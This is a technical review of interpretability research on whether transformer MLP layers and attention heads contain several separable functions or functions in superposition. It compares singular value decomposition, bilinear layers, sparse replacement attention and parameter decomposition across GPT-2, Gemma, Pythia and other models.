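About half of the 37,000 directions that Ahmad and colleagues masked belong to MLP layers. GPT-2 Small has only 12 MLP layers, which together hold twice as many weights as its attention heads, so they are the obvious place to look for components with many functions. But there is less evidence about them than about attention heads, mainly because the activation function between W_in and W_out makes singular directions much harder to interpret.

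### How the activation function mixes orthogonal directions

Unlike the 64 dimensions inside a head, the neurons of an MLP layer can't be rotated without changing the output, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. A ReLU, for example, turns the neuron values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45°, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The neurons are therefore a special set of axes, and the singular vectors generally do not line up with them.

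A layer with two neurons shows what follows. Let the input be (a, b), and let

```
W_in = [ 2   1 ]
       [ 2  −1 ]
```

The columns are orthogonal, so the singular input directions are a and b. The first direction raises both neurons, and the second raises one and lowers the other. Suppose W_out reads the sum of the two neurons along one singular direction and their difference along the other, so the two matrices line up perfectly. Without an activation function, the sum would be 4a and the difference 2b, which are two independent functions, but a ReLU changes this result.

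| Input (a, b) | Neurons before ReLU | Neurons after ReLU | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 4 | 2 |

On its own, b changes the sum when it shouldn't and produces only half the difference it should. Adding a doubles b's effect on the difference because a keeps the second neuron above zero. The two directions are orthogonal before and after the ReLU, but they still fail the two-way removal test. GELU is smoother than ReLU but has the same kind of effect.

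The sign of a direction matters too. If b is −1 and a is 0, the neuron activations are (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), so the positive and negative ends of the same input direction activate different neurons. W_out can then map the two ends to unrelated outputs. In an OV matrix, reversing the sign of the input only reverses the sign of the output.

Comparing the number of functions with the rank is also less clear for MLP layers than for heads. In GPT-2 Small, W_in and W_out each have at most 768 singular directions, but the layer has 3,072 neurons. If each neuron computed a different function, the decomposition would return a quarter as many directions as there are functions. The neurons' input vectors would also overlap, since 3,072 vectors cannot all be orthogonal in 768 dimensions. Such a layer would be in strict superposition relative to the residual stream but not relative to its neurons.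 Theoretical work on computation in superposition is mostly about superposition relative to neurons, a more demanding case in which a layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

### Reading singular directions as lists of words

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, credit Millidge and Black (2022) with showing that singular vectors of MLP and attention matrices often correspond to interpretable clusters of words. The method is to list the tokens most aligned with a singular vector, as Ahmad and colleagues later did for their logit receptors. It works for the output vectors of OV matrices and W_out, which write to the residual stream, and for the input vectors of W_in, which read from it.

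Millidge and Black worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They labelled the top 40 directions of every W_in by hand, 960 in all, and counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth, and random matrices gave no themes. The positive and negative ends of a direction often had different themes, which an MLP layer could use as separate functions, as the b direction in the example shows. MLP layers also seemed to cover more unrelated topics than heads did, as one would expect if 24 layers have to handle all of language.

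These lists are suggestive, but the judgements are subjective. When Millidge and Black had GPT-3 do the labelling, the results differed from their own on whether interpretability declines among the weaker directions. A list of related words also does not show that the layer uses the direction on real text, or that the direction has the effect its words imply.

Manvi and Tajreen of Aquin Labs partly tested that last point. They took directions that the MLP layers of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, write to the residual stream. They added each direction to the stream and used rank correlation to compare the resulting change in the logits with the change that the unembedding matrix predicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the word list predicts the effect perfectly.

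| Layers | Average rank correlation for MLP directions |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 |

In the early layers, the word lists say almost nothing about what a direction does to the output. This is unsurprising, because later layers transform whatever an early layer writes. It does mean that reading singular vectors as words is a reasonable method only near the end of the model. (Manvi and Tajreen used a variant of the SVD, discussed below, so the figures for ordinary singular directions could differ somewhat.)

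Looking only at the strongest directions can miss others that the model uses. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of transformer weight matrices with those expected of random matrices, and finds clear differences among both the smallest and the largest values. The singular vectors for both groups overlap considerably with the directions in which the model's activations vary most. Similarly, in attention heads, the directions needed for a task often have small singular values.

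### The MLP masks

Ahmad and colleagues trained masks for W_in and W_out that, like the masks for the OV matrices, replace a masked direction's value with its value from the corrupted prompt. In W_in this replacement happens before the GELU, so masking one direction can affect others.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the original prompt gives the input (1, 1), the corrupted prompt gives (0, 1), and the task depends only on the difference between the neurons. Masking the a direction changes the input to (0, 1), which reduces the difference from 2 to 1. Training would therefore tend to keep a, even though a adds nothing to the difference by itself. A high mask in W_in can mean that a direction carries information the task needs, or only that it keeps the right neurons active.

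The only published result for MLP layers is a figure showing the masks of W_in and W_out in all 12 layers for the IOI task. There is no MLP figure for the Greater-Than or pronoun tasks. Ahmad and colleagues describe the masks in general as "activating only a handful of directions per layer", but the masks for IOI keep about 3,200 directions, an average of about 270 per layer. The paper does not report how many of these are in heads and how many are in MLP layers.

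The paper analyses only attention heads, such as head 9.6, in detail. It does not propose a role, list tokens or run a separate intervention for any individual MLP direction. The MLP masks also cannot be checked against the known IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues mostly left MLP layers out of it. The abstract's claim that a single "head or MLP" contains independent computations therefore has some support for heads and almost none for MLP layers.

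### Detector-effector units

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, ICML 2026) is the most direct attempt to break MLP layers into singular directions. Xue and Andrzejak call each term of the decomposition a detector-effector unit, with the input vector as the detector and the output vector as the effector. A second method, subspace contribution analysis, measures how much a single unit directly contributes to the model's predictions.

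Each unit of W_out writes its effector to the residual stream, and the contributions sum exactly. Its detector is harder to interpret because it responds to a weighted sum of 3,072 neuron values, each of which has passed through the GELU. The singular vector alone therefore isn't enough to determine which inputs activate the unit. The detectors of W_in are directions in the residual stream, but its effectors only raise or lower neuron values before the GELU. No unit of a single matrix covers the whole path from the layer's input to its output, as a function of the layer must.

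Xue and Andrzejak report that, on GPT-2-family models, their framework finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder. They also emphasise that it stays faithful to the original weights. Both are practical advantages, but they would hold for a random matrix too, so neither is evidence that the units correspond to functions. That evidence would have to come from the contribution analysis, ideally repeated with rotated singular vectors, as in the rotation control for heads.

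### Is a single decomposition enough?

Manvi and Tajreen argue that decomposing a whole MLP matrix at once is a mistake. In Gemma-2-2B, each layer's output matrix has 9,216 columns, one per neuron. They split this matrix into blocks of 512 neurons and decomposed each block separately. Their default settings give 18 blocks with two directions each, or 36 directions per layer. They then measured the share of the layer's output energy (its squared length) that lies along each direction on ordinary text, minus the share along a random direction.

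In layer 12, the share averaged 12.2% for the blocks and 1.5% for the same number of directions from the whole matrix. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single decomposition summarises the layer's output poorly.

I think these numbers support nearly the opposite conclusion. The singular directions of the whole matrix are orthogonal, so their shares of the energy cannot add up to more than 100%, and 36 of them cannot average more than 2.8%. At 1.5% each, they capture about 54% of the energy, which is a lot for 36 directions out of 2,304. The shares of the block directions add up to about 440%, which is possible only if many of these directions are nearly the same, so the blocks seem to share one or a few dominant directions. The blocks also have no natural meaning, since reordering the neurons of an MLP layer doesn't change what it computes.

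Their result for the input side is more useful. Gemma's MLP layers are gated, so they have two input matrices, W_up and W_gate. Each neuron multiplies its W_up output by an activation function of its W_gate output. The directions of W_up alone failed Manvi and Tajreen's tests, but the directions passed once they scaled each neuron's weights by its average gate value over the text. Scaling the neurons changes which directions the decomposition produces, so this shows in practice that an input matrix can't be analysed apart from its nonlinearity.

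Scaling by the average gate value is only a partial fix, though. The average describes no particular input, and it is the same for a neuron that is fully on half the time and one that is always half on. Manvi and Tajreen also relaxed some pass thresholds for the scaled matrices and kept the best result from a search over settings, so their perfect pass rate (182 out of 182 matrices) is less impressive than it sounds.

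### Removing the nonlinearity

Another response is to change the layer. A bilinear MLP keeps the gating but drops the activation function, so its neurons compute

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron is then a product of two linear functions of x. If we choose any direction in the layer's output, the amount written along it is a quadratic expression, xᵀQx, with a symmetric matrix Q that depends only on the weights. The eigendecomposition of Q, a close relative of the SVD, gives

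xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ · x)²

where the qᵢ are orthogonal vectors and the λᵢ are positive or negative strengths. This is exact for every input and runs from the layer's input to its output, which no decomposition of W_in or W_out achieves in an ordinary MLP.

Pearce and colleagues used this decomposition in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and found interpretable low-dimensional structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. From the weights alone, they could construct adversarial examples, detect overfitting and identify small circuits in a language model. These results are stronger than word lists, because a wrong reading of the weights would probably not produce a working adversarial example.

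Exactness still does not guarantee that the eigenvectors match functions. Take a single neuron that multiplies two features, x₁x₂. If the features are 0 or 1, this is their AND. The decomposition is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

so one simple function takes two terms, and neither eigenvector lies along a feature. An earlier paper on bilinear layers, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), also notes that features derived from weights in this way need not be sparse, meaning that they may be active on many inputs at once.

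Unlike a single SVD, this method could yield more input directions than the stream has dimensions, which is an advantage for testing superposition. The eigenvectors for one output direction are orthogonal, but each output direction of a bilinear layer has its own matrix Q, and the eigenvectors of different Qs can overlap. Pearce and colleagues present bilinear layers as a drop-in replacement for current activation functions, but GPT-2 was not trained with them, and their findings may not carry over to a layer with a GELU.

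For an existing model, one can instead hold the input fixed. A given input switches each neuron in a ReLU layer on or off, and the layer then acts as a single matrix. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related idea to find a linear equivalent of a whole language model's computation on one input. These maps use very few dimensions, and their singular vectors often decode to meaningful words. The maps can also steer the model towards a concept in unrelated text.

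However, the matrix changes with the input. In the two-neuron example, the singular directions are a and b when both neurons are on. If the second neuron is off, the only remaining direction is (2, 1)/√5, a blend of a and b. Singular directions found this way describe a function only if they recur across many inputs.

### Neurons as an alternative

If the activation function singles out the neurons, they may be better units than singular directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. They use this to trace circuits through neurons without training a dictionary.

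Training dynamics may explain why neurons specialise. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *JoMA*, analyse how a transformer's attention and MLP weights develop together in training. In their simplified model, the activation function makes a neuron learn mostly from inputs that already activate it. If a neuron's weights start close to one cluster of inputs and far from the others, training moves them closer to that cluster. However, the analysis assumes that all token embeddings are orthogonal, which removes the crowding that is supposed to cause superposition.

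Sparse circuits can also include neurons that have several functions. If a neuron helped with French grammar in one text and baseball scores in another, each circuit could still involve only a few neurons. Millidge and Black turned to singular directions partly because most of the neurons they looked at seemed to write a mixture of unrelated words. Such mixtures are only weak evidence of superposition, as are polysemantic neurons generally.

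### How far the prediction has been tested

The work on attention heads includes a toy model whose functions the researchers chose, a rotation control in a real language model, and edits to single directions that change what a later head attends to. The work on MLP layers includes none of these. It shows that many singular directions have readable word lists and that a few of them account for much of a layer's output, but not that two directions in the same layer perform separate functions.

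A good first experiment would be to run the two-way removal test on the directions of W_in. Deleting a term of W_out never affects the other terms, as in an OV matrix, but a deletion in W_in passes through the GELU and could disturb any function that shares the same neurons. If each of two behaviours survived deletion of the other's directions in W_in, while deleting random directions of the same strength did more damage, that would be evidence that the functions are separate. Showing that a layer computes more functions than it has neurons (3,072) would be much harder, and an SVD cannot do it because it returns at most 768 directions.

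## Methods that allow more functions than dimensions

A matrix's singular directions are orthogonal, and there are no more of them than its rank, so they cannot be used to count functions in strict superposition. Counting those functions requires a method that allows directions to overlap and to outnumber the rank.

A matrix with distinct singular values has only one singular value decomposition, but it can be written as a sum of overlapping parts in infinitely many ways, with any number of parts above the rank. Researchers choose among these sums by looking for one in which the network uses only a few parts on any one input. This criterion is sensible because superposition itself depends on sparse functions, but the parts they find depend partly on how strongly they enforce sparsity.

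### Low-rank sparse attention

He et al. train a much wider attention layer to imitate an existing one. Each attention layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, so its OV matrices have 768 dimensions in total. The replacement has about 6,000 units, eight times as many. Each unit reads one direction at the source tokens and writes one direction at the destination. At any position, only the 64 most active units write to the residual stream. Training minimises the squared difference between the two layers' outputs.

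Ideally, each unit would also have its own simple attention rule. But accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 64 query and key dimensions, so He and colleagues kept all 64 and had groups of 64 units share a QK matrix. This gives 96 QK matrices, compared with 12 in the original layer. A group is almost an ordinary head, except that its output directions can overlap and switch on and off separately. He and colleagues acknowledge that the sharing makes it less clear whether one can understand the units independently.

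To relate the units to the original heads, they calculated how much each head contributes to each unit's output and counted the heads needed to reach 90%.

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| one | about a half |
| two | about a quarter |
| three | about an eighth |
| more than three | about an eighth |

The 25% that the paper reports elsewhere for units spread over several heads seems to include only units that need three or more heads. Including those that need two raises the share to about half. One unit, which continues repeated phrases with "you", comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, so this could be redundancy.

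The same figures imply that original heads contain several units. Every layer uses at least 64 units, and about half of them come mainly from one head, so at least one of the 12 heads must be the main source of three or more. But the design makes this almost inevitable, because each unit can write only one direction. A head that needs 20 output directions to copy names has to be split into 20 units, even if copying names is all it does.

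The units can also be narrower than what most people would call a function. On the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta, three units bring forward the number 36. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. One could count these units as three functions or as one function that uses three directions.

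The total of 6,000 is weak evidence about the original layer, because the researchers set it in advance and most of the units turned out to be inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests that random initialisation is partly responsible for the inactive units, because it does not account for the low-dimensional subspace that attention outputs occupy. Starting each group of units inside the subspace of one original head left far fewer units inactive and improved the reconstruction. However, this ties each group to one head from the start, which could reduce the number of units that later appear to extend over several heads.

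In a test of different starting points on Pythia-160M, the replacement left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Starting from the original QK matrices gave 11.2%, and freezing them at their original values gave 12.4%. He and colleagues conclude that the trained units learn attention rules that the original matrices do not contain. These rules improve the fit, but they make it less clear that the method describes the original layer, as it is meant to. The replacement may be recovering rules that the original heads carry out jointly, or it may produce a similar output in a different way. The unexplained part could include very rare features, for which superposition is most useful.

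### Anthropic's replacement layer

Jermyn and colleagues also tried a replacement layer, but allowed each unit as many dimensions as it needed. They kept the units simple with a penalty of the form

[N(QK) × N(OV)]^β, with β between ½ and 1

where N is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A small calculation shows why β has to lie in this range. Suppose a skip-trigram needs a QK matrix and an OV matrix that each have norm 1. At β = 0.75, two skip-trigrams in one unit cost (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.8, while two separate units cost 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty favours splitting them. Now take an induction rule with norm 10 in both matrices. As a single unit it costs 100^0.75 = 32. Splitting it into ten units that each copy one direction costs 10 × 10^0.75 = 56, because each of them still needs the whole matching rule. The penalty therefore keeps the induction rule together, where He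 and colleagues' design would divide it.

Some units learned specific skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. The researchers had trouble scaling the layer to many units, and they had to tune several settings without a clear measure of which version was better. They suspected poor optimisation and still thought the approach could probably work, but they set it aside for simpler experiments on separate aspects of attention. The attempt therefore gives little evidence for or against superposition.

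In one of the simpler experiments, researchers tried to explain a head's attention pattern as a sum of matched pairs, each with one query feature and one key feature. When each feature was a single direction, they struggled to get the normalised squared error below about 0.25 while using far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the fit, and adding more features did not help. The researchers suspected that single directions were the wrong unit and moved on to features with several dimensions.

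He et al. ran into the same difficulty when they reduced the query and key dimensions. Two groups using different methods thus found that attention rules are hard to break into single directions. This is a reason for caution about labels on individual QK directions, such as those Ahmad et al. gave to the name movers.

Anthropic returned to the question in *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions* (2025). Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, cite the article among the efforts that show how hard it is to decompose computations spread over several heads. Their own method decomposes the model's weights.

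### Decomposing the weights

A replacement layer is a different network, so it may compute the right output in a different way from the original layer. Parameter decomposition avoids this by writing the original weights as a sum of parts, each of which should correspond to one mechanism. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the attribution-based version, which uses gradients to estimate which parts matter on a given input. These estimates are only somewhat accurate.

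One of its test cases was the compressed computation model described earlier. The researchers checked whether they could remove random combinations of inactive parts without changing the output much. Since that model's advantage probably did not come from superposition, this test no longer shows whether the method can recover functions stored in superposition.

The attribution-based version also required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented a version that used less compute, was more robust, and better recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. Each part is a rank-one matrix, like a singular direction, but the parts can overlap, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

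*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a whole language model. A separate network assigns each part an importance between 0 and 1 at every token position. The training loss rewards decompositions in which few parts are important at a time and the unimportant ones can be removed without changing the model's output. With a remainder term included, the parts sum exactly to the original weights.

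### Why any combination must be removable

The crucial condition is that one must be able to remove any combination of the unimportant parts, wholly or partly, without doing damage. Removing all of them together is a weaker test, because two parts might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing while removing either one does damage. Under the stricter condition, both count as important. Nobody can try every combination, so the stochastic version samples them at random. The Goodfire researchers also use gradient ascent to search for the combinations that do the most damage.

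This condition guards against invented parts. Take a matrix that copies the plane of the three grammatical genders, whose vectors are at 120° to one another. Two parts are enough, one for each coordinate, but feminine and neuter words need both. A decomposition could look sparser by using one part for each gender and marking only the matching part as important. On a masculine word, (1, 0), the masculine part alone gives the right output. The feminine part is marked as unimportant, so leaving it on should not change the output. But its vector's dot product with the input is −½, so it adds −½ × (−½, √3/2) = (0.25, −0.43). The output is then 32% too long and 19° off the correct direction. This raises the loss, so training moves away from the invented parts.

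Functions that overlap slightly can still remain separate parts. Suppose a matrix copies two unrelated features whose directions have an overlap of 1/8. When only one feature is present, the part that copies the other adds an error of 1/8, which later layers may well tolerate. As in the earlier examples, the singular directions of this matrix blend the two features, so a description based on them would need both directions whenever either feature appears, with contributions of 0.84 and 0.58.

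### What the decomposition found

The Goodfire researchers trained a four-layer model for this work, with 67 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each attention layer has six heads of 128 dimensions. To measure how much of the model the parts capture, they switched on different sets of parts, left out the remainder, and compared the model's prediction loss on ordinary text.

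| Parts switched on | Loss |
|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 |
| all parts | 2.72 |
| important parts, the others partly on at random | 2.84 |
| parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Only about 205 parts are important at each position, so a loss of 2.94 is respectable. But the original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training compute, so the sparse description leaves out much of what the model learned later.

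The decomposition also fails under a sustained search for harmful combinations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Setting all the model's weights to zero gives a KL divergence of 67.

The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, and a rough calculation supports them. If 1,000 inactive functions each add a small error of random sign to a reading, the errors mostly cancel, and their total is about 32 times the typical error. An adversary who keeps only the positive errors can raise the total to about 400 times. Functions in real superposition would therefore fail under a strong enough adversarial search, even if the decomposition had identified them all correctly.

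### Parts and dimensions

The method could have found more parts than dimensions, because the researchers gave it 38,912 parts for 24 matrices whose ranks add up to at most 18,432. Only 9,972 of those parts stayed in use.

The second layer, the one studied most closely, has 848 live parts, with 15 in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix, 97 in the output matrix and the remaining 462 in the two MLP matrices. No matrix in this layer has more live parts than its maximum rank of 768. The first and last layers have 3,709 and 3,472 live parts, so their MLP matrices might exceed that limit, but the layer totals are not enough to tell whether they do.

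These counts are more informative than the number of units in a replacement layer. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted in a slightly different way, stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. Sparse dictionaries for MLP layers, by contrast, kept gaining features as they grew.

A single head may contain more parts of the value matrix than it has dimensions, even though the layer as a whole does not. The value parts seem to be spread across the heads, as most query and key parts are. If most of the 226 value parts have weight in a given head, they must overlap in its 128 dimensions, though they could all be orthogonal in the layer's 768. Some of those weights may be too small to matter, so one would need to check how many value parts affect what each head does.

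The low totals don't rule out strict superposition. A small model may have fewer functions to store, and the search for harmful combinations may discourage overlapping parts. Some parts also contained more than one function. The researchers saw signs that some served two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along the part's direction or against it. They also describe a toy model that runs 64 circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide, where groups of eight circuits add up to a single rank-one matrix. Penalizing the number of important parts doesn't encourage splitting a group into its eight circuits.

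They therefore added a penalty on how often each part is important. In simplified form, the penalty for a part that is important on n tokens is n × log₂(1 + n). One part that is important on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of about 9,970, while two parts that are important on 500 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 8,970. This encourages splitting, but the amount of splitting depends on the penalty's weight. The researchers say they are not confident that this or the other terms of their loss are the best choices.

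### One head, several attention rules

The second layer provides good evidence that heads share functions. One query part and one key part, both active on more than 96% of tokens, together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query part strongly reduced this attention in every head that had it, while removing any other query part made no noticeable difference. Head 1, the strongest of these heads, gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, though it would ordinarily be called a "previous token head".

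The same query part also works with a different key part, which responds to punctuation, newlines and other boundaries and is important on 16% of tokens. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries, at short distances in some heads and long distances in others. Head 1 also takes part, so it seems to have at least two attention rules, which share a query direction but have separate key directions.

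Removing the shared query part would disrupt both rules, so a test of whether each rule can be removed without disrupting the other would have to target the key parts. The published ablation targets the query part. It shows that attention to recent tokens extends across heads, but it does not separate the two rules.

Some rules act in only part of the layer. A query part that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" pairs with key parts for "it" and "there", mainly in head 3 but also in head 5. The two pairs overlap in function, since both respond to phrases such as "it is".

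When several heads attend to the previous token, they mostly read from different subspaces. The researchers suggest that this lets the layer move more information than one head could carry. If so, a limit on dimensions helps explain why functions extend over several heads, but using more heads addresses that limit without requiring overlapping directions. The evidence is weak because the measured similarities are close to those of random matrices.

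### Testing a small circuit against its own omissions

The prompt "The princess lost" illustrates a risk in all work with masks. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the parts behind this prediction, testing each set only as a whole, without trying other combinations. They found a circuit of six parts that gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The circuit looked easy to interpret, with one path carrying femaleness from "princess" and another detecting the verb.

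But when an adversary could switch the omitted parts back on in harmful combinations, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that accounted for such combinations needed 150 parts, and the probability still fell to 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they are not the only relevant parts. One of the six, in the first MLP layer, was also polysemantic, responding to both women's names and scientific text.

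The same objection applies to the masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, because they also trained without an adversary. The effect might be smaller there, since most of those masks replace an activation instead of deleting it.

The researchers also used the Goodfire model for a rare test of a single direction in an MLP layer. They found a part that becomes active almost only at the start of emoticons, and changed its output vector so that the model would complete them with "o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked, with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case. The result still suggests that at least one function in an MLP layer has a part that is used for little else.

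### Comparing the parts with singular directions

The Goodfire researchers describe their method as similar to a singular value decomposition, except that it can return more parts than the rank and accounts for each part's effect on the output. Applying both methods to the same head would test whether the difference matters. The test would compare each live part with its nearest singular direction, using randomly rotated singular vectors as a baseline, and count how many parts the head needs.

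| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Parts match singular directions | Orthogonal sharing, so the simpler method is enough |
| Orthogonal parts that do not match | Functions of similar strength, whose singular directions are nearly arbitrary |
| Overlapping parts, fewer than the rank | Overlap without a shortage of dimensions |
| Overlapping parts, more than the rank | Strict superposition, if removal tests confirm the parts |

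The last result would need the most checking, since a sparsity penalty can favour narrow parts. One check would be to build a head with 30 known functions on orthogonal directions and run the same decomposition on it. If the decomposition returned about 30 parts for this head but more than 64 for a trained head of rank 64, the penalty alone would be unlikely to explain the result.

Head 9.7 of GPT-2 Small would be a good place to start applying stochastic parameter decomposition to attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues have already identified the head's "his" and "their" directions, and earlier researchers have applied the method to a single layer of the same model. If the decomposition also returned separate parts for "his" and "their", the case for two functions would no longer depend on the SVD. If it returned one part for choosing pronouns, or several that didn't match the two directions,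 the "his" and "their" labels would need revising.
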